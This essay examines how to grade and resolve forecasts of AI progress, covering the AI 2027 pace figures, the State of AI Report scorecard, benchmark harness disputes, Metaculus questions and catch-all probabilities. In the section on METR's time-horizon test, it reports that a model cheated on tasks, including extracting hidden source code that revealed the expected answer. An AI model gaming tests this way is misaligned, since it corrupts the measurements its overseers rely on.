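The AI Futures Project concludes that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It reached this figure by combining the predictions within each category and then combining the categories. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on pace.

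The group prefers the lower figure because it is less certain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much will be available. That reason is sensible, and the choice hardly seems self-serving, since it makes the scenario look less accurate. But the choice has a large effect on the dates. The table stretches the scenario's timetable, counted from April 2025, to fit each pace.

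| Pace of progress | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 84% | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 75% | summer 2027 | late 2028 |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |

The 65 percent row matches the AI Futures Project's dates. The project also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Accounting for that slower growth with a newer model gives dates from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

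One prediction has two multipliers because the group published a graph of METR's 80 percent time horizon and later found that it had drawn the curve wrongly. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the one that the group's model implied. Readers saw the published curve, so 0.66 is the forecast's grade. The 1.04 tests the model, as Crox's re-run tested the Biological Anchors model. The test is narrow because the group chose the curve from the model runs in which AI matches the best human coders in March 2027. The match supports the early part of that path but is little evidence about the full range of dates that the model allowed.

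### What a pace multiplier leaves out

A pace multiplier shows which parts of a scenario are running late and by how much. But it is not a proper score, because a scenario describes a single path and gives no probabilities for the others.

The multiplier is the forecast time divided by the actual time. A grader who penalises its distance from 1 can reward a forecaster for publishing the date she thinks is less likely. Suppose she believes that a milestone has a 30 percent chance of taking one year and a 70 percent chance of taking three. If she publishes three years and it takes one, the multiplier is 3 and the penalty is 2, so her expected penalty is 0.60. If she publishes one year and it takes three, the multiplier is one third and the penalty is 0.67, so her expected penalty is only 0.47.

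Averaging multipliers can also hide how a scenario went wrong, since some things may have happened faster than predicted and others much more slowly. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in *AI 2027*, while the SWE-bench score barely moved. A multiplier of 0.65 is a good guide to later dates only if progress keeps following the scenario's path at that reduced speed. If another method takes over, there may be no point on that path that matches the state of AI.

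A wrong starting point can also look like slow progress. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI software research when the scenario began. As a result, its figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original figure for the start. This looks like almost no progress, but there was some when measured from the corrected starting figure. The mistake was about the situation in early 2025 rather than the speed of later progress.

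The group graded the scenario's descriptions of events without a formula and judged most of them to be on pace. Some of these predictions were easy, and the group acknowledges that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when it published the scenario. Others were vague. *AI 2027* said that companies would update their models frequently instead of finishing them once, and the group counted this as correct. A reader commented that the prediction deserved about a B, because he had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week.

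Writing down an exception in advance helped but did not settle every case. The scenario predicted that AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as some in 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excluded cases in which users had deliberately prompted the behaviour. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample but is unsure how much it counts, because users had prompted only some of the behaviour.

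### The State of AI scorecard

Since 2018, the annual *State of AI Report* has ended with a list of predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. By the 2026 edition they had graded 69, and the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Full hits make up 48 percent. If each partial hit counts as half, the figure is

$$\frac{33 + 0.5\times 13}{69} = 57\% .$$

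The authors define a partial hit as a prediction that was right in its direction but failed a specific condition. It may have had the wrong size or the wrong company, or come close to a threshold without crossing it. They publish a reason for every verdict and invite readers to disagree, which makes it possible to check how consistently they apply the definition. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes these verdicts:

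| Prediction | Reason for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A hybrid image model matches the record with a tenth of the parameters | It "almost matched" the record, with 89.53% against 90.88% | Hit |
| An AI song reaches the top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits of 2024 | An earlier song had already done it, and another reached number 27 in Germany | Hit |
| Game-playing agents that use transformers surpass humans in rich environments | Two systems made progress in this direction | Hit |
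| Regulators or others investigate an AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election | Not yet, but there was still time | Partial |
| A group spends over $1 billion training one model | Not quite yet | Miss |
| Apple's research speeds up the move to AI on personal devices | Apple's own research didn't drive the trend | Miss |

The image model meets neither condition for a hit. It scored below the record, and it had 475 million parameters compared with 2.44 billion, which is about a fifth rather than a tenth. By the authors' definition, it deserves half credit at most. But they graded themselves too harshly on Apple. They call it their cleanest example of picking the right trend and the wrong protagonist, which earns half credit under their definition.

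The authors also state that they never edit a prediction after publishing it, but they note on the scorecard that the 2024 edition broadened one. In the scorecard's version, a large AI company "acquires or builds" a company making chips to run AI models. The authors graded this a hit partly because big cloud companies were building their own chips. Readers can correct for the change because it was disclosed, but the grade still applies to the broader version, not the original forecast.

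If a strict grader counted this prediction and the first three in the table as misses, the share of full hits would fall to 42 percent. If a lenient grader gave full credit for every partial hit, the share would be 67 percent. The sampling error on a hit rate from 69 independent predictions is about 6 points, so the grader's discretion is a larger source of uncertainty than the small number of predictions.

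Partial hits matter most in the latest batch. The authors gave that verdict to 5 of the 10 predictions from 2025, compared with 8 of the 59 from 2018 to 2024. The other five from 2025 were two hits and three misses, so the year's accuracy is 20 percent if partial hits get no credit and 45 percent if they get half. When the predictions came out, the commentary *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) cited an estimate by the AI model GPT-5 Pro that 3.1 of them would come true. The result is below that estimate at 2 hits and above it at 4.5 with half credit. Only the 2 hits are comparable, because the estimate was for predictions that came true, and they are weak evidence that the estimate was too high. If each prediction had an independent 31 percent chance, two or fewer would come true about 36 percent of the time.

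The authors graded one of the five partial hits too early. They had predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026. When they graded the prediction, opponents had won some primaries, but the November elections had not taken place. An evaluator should treat the outcome as censored and grade it after the vote.

A hit rate also counts a correct prediction of a likely event as much as a correct prediction of an unlikely one. In 2019 the authors predicted that no self-driving company would cover more than 15 million miles that year, and Waymo, the leader among the companies they list, drove 1.45 million. The authors note that they could have raised their score by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. Publishing a probability with each prediction would have solved this problem, because a proper score gives little reward for predicting what everyone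 already expects.

The authors are stricter about timing than Tetlock's experts. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It did, but not within a year, so they still scored the prediction as a miss. Their commentary mentions the later events, but they didn't change the score because they hold that a forecast must be able to be wrong about timing.

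### When partial credit is worth giving

The case for partial credit is that a yes-or-no verdict ignores how close a forecast was. A forecaster who expected a benchmark score of 90 percent when the result was 89 understood the technology better than one who expected 90 when the result was 50.

Proper scores can already reward being close, however. For dates, the CRPS does this with a formula fixed in advance, so no grader has to judge a forecaster's claim that she was nearly right. For categories, evaluators can define a hit, a partial hit and a miss beforehand. The forecaster can then publish a probability for each, and the evaluator can score them in the same way as the year-by-year forecasts of A and B.

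Giving half credit to predictions without probabilities encourages forecasters to choose two-part claims over simple ones that are more likely to come true in full. Suppose a simple claim has a 35 percent chance of coming true. The first part of a two-part claim has a 60 percent chance, and if it happens, the second has a 30 percent chance. Both parts therefore come true 18 percent of the time, and only the first comes true 42 percent of the time. If only full hits count, the simple claim scores higher on average, at 35 percent against 18. If the grader gives half credit when only the first part comes true, the two-part claim averages 39 percent and scores higher. The *State of AI Report* contains a prediction of this form, that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He issued an order against such laws, but the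 report found no matching ruling by the Court and graded the prediction as partial.

Vague wording gives the grader even more freedom. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) predicts, based on earlier research on hindsight, that forecasters who wrote "fair chance" will remember it as a high probability if the event happened and a low one if it didn't. This is not a measured result. There is better evidence that vagueness reduces accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded the probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal categories, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

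Giving rivals the same leniency is the safeguard with the most direct support. Tetlock's experts rarely did so on their own, and in the invented example above, a small credit closed the gap only when the hedgehog alone received it. An evaluator can apply this rule without deciding whether any excuse is true. If A gets credit because her method was on course when another method reached the threshold first, so does every forecaster whose method was on course, including those who predicted a later date. The evaluator must also check the forecasts that succeeded, because excusing only the misses would select forecasts by their outcome.

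Fixing the rules beforehand would have prevented some of the inconsistent verdicts in the *State of AI Report*. For example, the report gave half credit to one prediction that had not come true "yet" and none to another. But the rule for the image model was already clear, and the report still counted a near miss as a hit. A second person grading the predictions would probably have caught that error.

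The evidence for independent graders is thinner. LeCompte describes a public clearing house that would measure forecasters' records, but this was only a proposal by Tetlock. The *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* agrees with the official verdicts on the 2024 predictions about Apple's research, the AI-written paper and the video game, but those were easy to judge. A stronger test would use borderline predictions and hide the forecasters' own verdicts from the second grader. The commentator who checked the 2024 verdicts took a similar precaution with the 2025 predictions, writing down his own probabilities before he opened betting markets on them so that the market prices would not influence him.

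## Writing, resolving and reporting threshold forecasts

Even a strict grader can't score a forecast if its wording leaves open whether any system has reached the threshold. Several AI results from 2026 pass or fail the same threshold depending on a detail of the test. If a forecaster didn't specify that detail, her forecast could receive either of two scores, and people could dispute which one applies.

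### One system, several scores

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find its *50 percent time horizon*, the length of software task that it completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

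| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR drops the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Suppose a forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that Sol's horizon would exceed 24 hours. Her Brier score would be 0.09 under METR's standard rule and 0.49 under either of the other two rules. METR had its standard rule before it tested Sol, so a forecast that mentioned only "METR's time horizon" should resolve as no. Dropping the cheated attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a long horizon, so that rule is less neutral than it sounds.

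The "no" is still uncertain, because the interval around 11.3 hours includes 24 hours and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The forecaster could have removed this doubt about the resolution by specifying METR's central estimate under its standard rule, "whether or not METR considers it reliable". She could instead have waited for a figure that METR trusts, but that might take years if models keep becoming too capable for the tasks to measure.

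GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

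OpenAI had complained in July about the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should not need those settings, and wants one interface for comparing companies. Both positions are reasonable, because a buyer wants to know what the product can do and a researcher may want to compare models under equal conditions. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each with its harness.

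A forecast that some system would pass 50 percent in 2026 resolves yes on either of Astra's scores, but a forecast of 90 percent depends on which score counts. If the forecaster wrote it before September and named no harness, the Standard score should count, because Standard was the official test at the time. The forecaster could have avoided the ambiguity by adding "on the harness that ARC Prize uses for every company".

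Mixing the two harnesses also distorts estimates of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

Prediction markets on the same benchmark also had rules that were changed or still undecided after betting opened. While Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was open, ARC Prize changed its scoring rules, and the market's creator adopted the new, more generous ones because the original scoring data were not public. On a companion market about which laboratory would reach 50% first, the creator was still considering after it opened whether to exclude systems that wrap extra software around an existing model. People who had already bet may therefore have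 bet on a different event from the one that would decide the market.

### Tests that change or disappear

In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, fixing errors in 42 percent of them. Forecasts made before then referred to the old problems, so an evaluator should resolve them using scores on the old set if anyone still reports those. A forecaster may have suspected errors and lowered her forecast to allow for them, and switching to the corrected set would then penalise her for being right. If no scores on the old set exist, the corrected set is the closest substitute. Every forecaster could have allowed for the change if the criteria had included a sentence such as "if Epoch corrects the problems, the corrected version counts from that day".

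OpenAI concluded from its audit that SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, no longer measured coding ability, and in February 2026 it stopped treating the test as a useful benchmark. Suppose someone had forecast a score of 90 percent by the end of 2026, and companies then stopped publishing results. If the forecast was about a published score, it resolves as no. If it was about what systems can do, the outcome is censored from the last date anyone ran the test, and only the part of the forecast before that date can be scored. The question's writer should have named a group to run the test if companies stopped publishing results, and specified whether faulty problems stay in the total.

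Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a median 40 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk grade for persuasion from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April, so the question resolved as "N/A" and nobody received a score for it. Read literally, the answer was no, because the grade had not risen and no longer could. Resolving the question that way would have given the median forecast a Brier score of 0.16.

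Annulling the question is fair only if the removal was unrelated to how the grade would have changed. There is no evidence that the two were related here, but a company that sets a grade can also abolish it. Suppose the grade has a 40 percent chance of rising, and the company abolishes the category in half the cases where the grade would have risen. Out of 100 such questions, 20 resolve as yes, 60 resolve as no, and 20 are annulled. A forecaster then gets her best average score by publishing 25 percent, the share of yes answers among the surviving questions, instead of the 40 percent she believes.

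If the survey had specified that the last published grade would stand, the question would have resolved as no. But respondents would have had to predict OpenAI's administrative decisions as well as its technology. For respondents to forecast persuasion alone, the survey would have had to name an outside test of persuasion as the fallback.

A forecast can be hard to resolve even when the forecaster wrote the criteria herself. In January 2026, one forecaster predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer she had decided the prediction was wrong, but she then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed, as she reports in *Hurtling through 2026*.

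### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Metaculus' question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear is one of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI, but it depends on a chatbot contest that no longer exists. An older version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to pass four tests: a Turing test, a set of language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and a video game.

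When a question requires an AI to pass several tests, the slowest test sets the date, whereas the fastest route sets it when routes compete. One disputed test can therefore delay the whole question. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave 60 percent to *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and 70 percent to *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, which had a 2025 deadline. The chance of both cannot be higher than 60 percent, and would be 42 percent if the two were independent. Both questions had closed by then and were awaiting resolution. The 60 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.16 if the Turing test question resolves as yes, and 0.36 if it resolves as no.

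In a Turing test, judges converse by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Metaculus requires a system that could reliably pass the kind of test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize* notes that the contest last ran in 2019, in a very different format, apparently without judges. Metaculus still opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* in 2021. The five forecasters' median was July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" about a month after opening it. If the contest had ended for good, "never" was the correct answer to the literal question, and the "Ambiguous" resolution cost anyone who gave it a high probability a good score.

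There is now strong evidence that AI can pass some Turing tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then pick which one was human. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it 73 percent of the time. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

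That result probably does not meet the Loebner condition. Metaculus' administrators have interpreted it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and five minutes of conversation gives a judge little time to probe. An evaluator should therefore record this part as "not yet" until someone runs a tougher test. The question should have specified the length of the conversations, the judges' expertise, the pass rate and whether the operators may write a persona. A newer Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), at least names the kind of test in its title. In October 2025, its forecasters expected a pass in May 2029.

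The other parts of the question have smaller gaps.

| Requirement | What is unclear | How to score it | Wording that would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Any "comparable" set of puzzles will do | Use Winogrande, the set that the question names | One named set and version |
| A top-quarter score on SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Outsiders seldom know what is in the training data | Not met until a developer documents the data | "On an exam written after training ended" |
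| All 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Whether reading guides to the game counts as play | Allow guides, since the limit covers only play | "Written guides are allowed", or the opposite |
| One "unified" system | Whether a product that switches between models qualifies | Accept it if it can explain its own answers on every test | "One model must take all four tests" |

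The limits on play time matter as much as the tasks. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), allows less than 30 minutes of play and was still open in November 2025. A system could meet the 100-hour limit years before the 30-minute one.

Metaculus also accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system passes, which gives companies a say in a question about their own products. In a dispute, the question's author and two experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, which may be long before the vote. Backdating is right for scoring forecasts of the date, but the evaluator has to exclude forecasts made between the announcement and the ruling, since those forecasters may have known the answer.

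### The catch-all probability

Good wording settles what happened, but it does nothing for a forecaster who left out the route by which it happened. She can allow for that with a catch-all probability, $q$:

$$P(\text{by } t) = (1-q)\,P_{\text{model}}(t) + q\,P_{\text{other}}(t).$$

Here $q$ is the probability that something outside the core model determines the outcome. The probability of reaching the threshold by date $t$ is $P_{\text{other}}(t)$ if that happens and $P_{\text{model}}(t)$ if it doesn't.

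The formula comes from "Probing the Improbable", a paper on catastrophic risk by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They examined arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the argument that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. If an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than that estimate.

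The same thing happens with dates. Suppose a model gives an AI milestone a 0.1 percent chance of arriving this year. The forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has left out something decisive, and that if it has, the milestone has a 20 percent chance of arriving. Her headline probability is $0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 2.1 percent, about 21 times the model's. If the milestone does arrive, her log score is 3.87, compared with 6.91 if she had used the model's probability.

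Leonard Smith, a statistician who works on climate and weather models, and several co-authors want scientists who publish a model's probabilities to state the probability of a "big surprise" as well. A big surprise occurs when something the model cannot represent makes its probabilities misleading. Smith and his co-authors keep this number separate from the model's probabilities, whereas Ord and his co-authors combine the two. An AI forecaster should publish both the combined forecast and the separate numbers, so that readers who need a date can use the combined forecast and those who disagree about $q$ can substitute their own value.

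Adding a catch-all can make the headline log score worse than the model's by at most $-\ln(1-q)$, because the headline probability of the outcome that occurs is at least $1-q$ times the model's. With $q$ at 20 percent, that limit is 0.22. The possible improvement has no upper limit, because the model may have given the outcome a probability close to zero.

Forecasters can easily misuse the formula by putting the model's raw dates into it. Forecaster B gave an unidentified rival a 15 percent chance of arriving each year and a 26.6 percent chance of winning by the end of 2029. If the rival doesn't win, A's method has a 13.6 percent chance of arriving in 2026, not the 10 percent in her model, because a method that isn't overtaken is more likely to have arrived early. Using 10 percent would have given B a headline figure of 20.8 percent for 2026 instead of the correct 23.5 percent.

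A rival route can only bring a date forward, but $q$ should also cover the case where a method stops improving for a reason the model doesn't include. Including that case means giving more weight to late dates in $P_{\text{other}}$. Hubbert would have needed a similarly broad $q$, because the surprise in his case removed a limit.

### Setting q from past failures

A forecaster can estimate $q$ by counting how often similar forecasts have failed because of something their models left out. Suppose she finds twelve comparable forecasts, each covering about four years, and judges that an unmodelled alternative changed the outcome of three. Her estimate of $q$ is then about 25 percent over four years, or 7 percent a year. But with only twelve cases, a standard 95 percent interval for the four-year figure runs from about 9 to 53 percent. The evidence is weaker still if a single advance in language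 models caused all three failures.

AlphaGo counts as a missing route under one way of forecasting Go and as a wrong growth rate under another, so two honest people could count the same history differently. Famous failures are easier to find than forecasts that came true, which pushes the estimate of $q$ up. A forecast can also come true on time through a route its author never considered. Those cases belong in the count for $q$, but people rarely look for them, which pushes the estimate down.

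Past failures also provide little evidence about $P_{\text{other}}$. Unexpected techniques brought forward the date of a 50 percent score on MATH, but robotics progressed more slowly than researchers had expected. A forecaster who assumes that every surprise will bring a threshold forward is making an additional forecast and should state it explicitly.

None of this justifies setting $q$ to zero, which is also an estimate and a much less plausible one. A forecaster can start with a rough count, publish the cases behind it, and show how her dates change when $q$ is halved or doubled. Over many forecasts, an evaluator can check whether unlisted routes decide about as many outcomes as the stated values of $q$ imply.

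### What to publish beforehand

Suppose forecaster A missed the date for the last benchmark and is now forecasting a new one. In January 2027 the leading method scores 70 on it, and she estimates that the method gains 10 points for every $200 million laboratories spend. She publishes the following record, in which each list gives the probabilities for 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, and 2031 or later.

| Item | What A publishes |
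|---|---|
| Threshold | Some system scores at least 90 |
| Headline forecast | 14, 21, 35, 18 and 12 percent |
| Model-only forecast | 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent |
| Catch-all probability | $q$ = 20 percent; if it applies, 30, 25, 15, 10 and 20 percent |
| Routes considered | The leading method, with more spending or more efficient training |
| External inputs | Spending of $200 million a year, with a likely range of $120 million to $300 million |
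| Permitted tools and cost | The benchmark owner's standard harness, no internet, at most $20,000 for the whole test; cheating counts as failure |
| Fallback criteria | A corrected version replaces the original; if the owner retires the test, a named university group runs the last version within three months |
| Baseline | The share of 20 earlier benchmarks that fell in each year after release: 15, 20, 20, 15 and 30 percent |
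| Scoring rule | Ranked score over the ends of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 |

She calculates the headline figure for 2029 as $0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 15 = 35$ percent, and the others in the same way. She doesn't have to divide up "2031 or later", because the scores that Taggart and colleagues recommend don't use anything after the cut-off.

The forecaster's list of routes has to be specific enough for someone else to tell whether the winning route is on it. If she listed "better algorithms", that would cover almost anything, and she would almost never lose on $q$. She should also state the current record on the test and the maximum possible score, which would have helped in the AI Digest survey. The organisers updated the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, so some people extrapolated from 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified and others from 72 percent. Some forecasts for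 RE-Bench were above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest score theoretically possible.

### What to report afterwards

In August 2027 a company announces that its new system scores 93. But the company used its own harness, and the system scores 86 on the standard one. In February 2028 an improved version scores 91 on the standard harness, within the cost limit, using a method that wasn't on A's list. A's report follows.

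| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Headline score (lower is better) | 0.55, for a threshold reached in 2028 |
| Baseline score | 0.74 |
| Route taken | A method not on the list; $q$ was 20 percent |
| Model-only score | 0.60 |
| Input-corrected check | The model predicted 80 for the end of 2027. Laboratories spent $150 million instead of $200 million, which lowers the prediction to 77.5. The method scored 76, within the stated error of 4 points |
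| Changes to the model | Same gain per dollar; new method added as a route; $q$ raised to 25 percent |

The headline score comes first because it measures the forecast that readers relied on. If A opened with the input-corrected check, a reader could conclude that she was off by only a point and a half, although that figure applies to a method that lost. The check still gives her reason to keep her estimate of what spending buys, at least up to a score of 76.

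Her rule about harnesses excluded the company's own software. If that software had counted, the threshold would have been crossed in 2027, and her score would have been 1.27 instead of 0.55. She wrote the rule into the forecast, so anyone can check it. If she had left it out, she would have had an incentive to argue for the standard harness in August.

She can also score $q$ itself as a forecast. She gave a 20 percent chance that something outside the model would decide the outcome, and it did, so her Brier score on that question is 0.64. One bad score doesn't show that 20 percent was too low, and the rise to 25 percent is a judgement that readers may reject.

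### What forecasters publish now

The AI Futures Project comes closest to this kind of report after the event. It publishes its numerical predictions and their grades in a spreadsheet, explains why it combined them as it did, and links to runs of its model with and without a slowdown in computing power and research staff. It also compares the model's dates with its members' forecasts. Stretching the *AI 2027* timeline and allowing for the slowdown puts full automation of coding in mid-2028. Two members give later medians, 2029 for Daniel Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Eli Lifland.

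That gap resembles the difference between a model-only forecast and a headline forecast, but readers cannot tell how much of it allows for missing routes. The group's method includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it has no rule for deciding when they are. A value of $q$ and a list of routes would provide that rule. The scenario also needs probabilities before anyone can score it against a baseline.

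Metaculus is stronger on what to publish beforehand. It gives a full distribution of dates, written criteria and a known scoring rule. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* argues for fixing the scoring method in advance, because once the results are known, someone can usually find a method that favours the outcome they prefer. But Metaculus's combined forecast comes from hundreds of people with different reasons, so there is no core model to check when it misses. Metaculus could partly fix this by pairing each important question with a second one that asks which of several named routes will reach the threshold first, with "none of these" as an option.

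The Forecasting Research Institute already collects written reasons from its forecasters, reports the medians of experts and superforecasters separately, and compares forecasters with simple rules such as continuing the current trend. A model-only forecast would make little sense for a panel whose members use many models or none, but the institute could ask each member for the probability $q$ that a route they haven't considered will decide the result. Comparing hundreds of these values with outcomes would give much better evidence than one forecaster's list of twelve old failures.

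### Cost and gaming

A ten-entry record is too much work for a casual prediction or a minor benchmark. Recording only the threshold, the headline distribution, the permitted tools and a fallback takes a few minutes and would have settled most of the disputes above. A forecaster can write the fallback and scoring rule once and reuse them for every benchmark. The full record is worth the effort when others will plan around the date or when the forecaster wants credit for her model.

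Vague questions can also waste much of forecasters' work. The "silver" Turing test question attracted 791 forecasters, and its resolution may come down to guessing what the judges of a defunct contest would have thought. A few hours of drafting would have been a small effort compared with theirs.

Resolving questions reliably with human arbitrators also takes time. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) uses 1,189 markets with known results to test whether groups of AI models resolve questions better than a single model. Kota describes single models as fairly accurate but unable to correct their own mistakes. Single models could suit routine questions, such as whether a score on an official leaderboard has passed 90, but they are a poor choice for deciding whether an AI system has cheated or is "unified", especially if the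 model comes from a company with a stake in the answer.

The more serious objection is that every extra condition gives someone another way to game the result. A forecaster could set a very low cost limit so that a threshold she expects to fall late cannot fall early. She could also choose a weak baseline, or claim a high $q$ so that no miss looks like her fault. Companies can exploit conditions by training for a named test or building a harness that suits it.

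A high $q$ is the easiest of these to deal with, because $q$ is part of the headline forecast and so affects the headline score. If A had set $q$ at 60 percent, her probability for 2029, her central year, would have been 25 percent instead of 35. If the threshold had been reached that year, her log score would have worsened from 1.05 to 1.39. Setting a high $q$ to excuse a possible surprise therefore worsens her score whenever the surprise doesn't happen.

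An unreasonable cost limit is harder to catch, because a proper score rewards an accurate forecast even of a silly event. The defence is to have someone other than the forecaster write and publish the threshold, limits and baseline before she gives her probabilities. When a company games the test, the forecaster can ask for a second result on problems the company has not seen, and commit beforehand to reporting both results.
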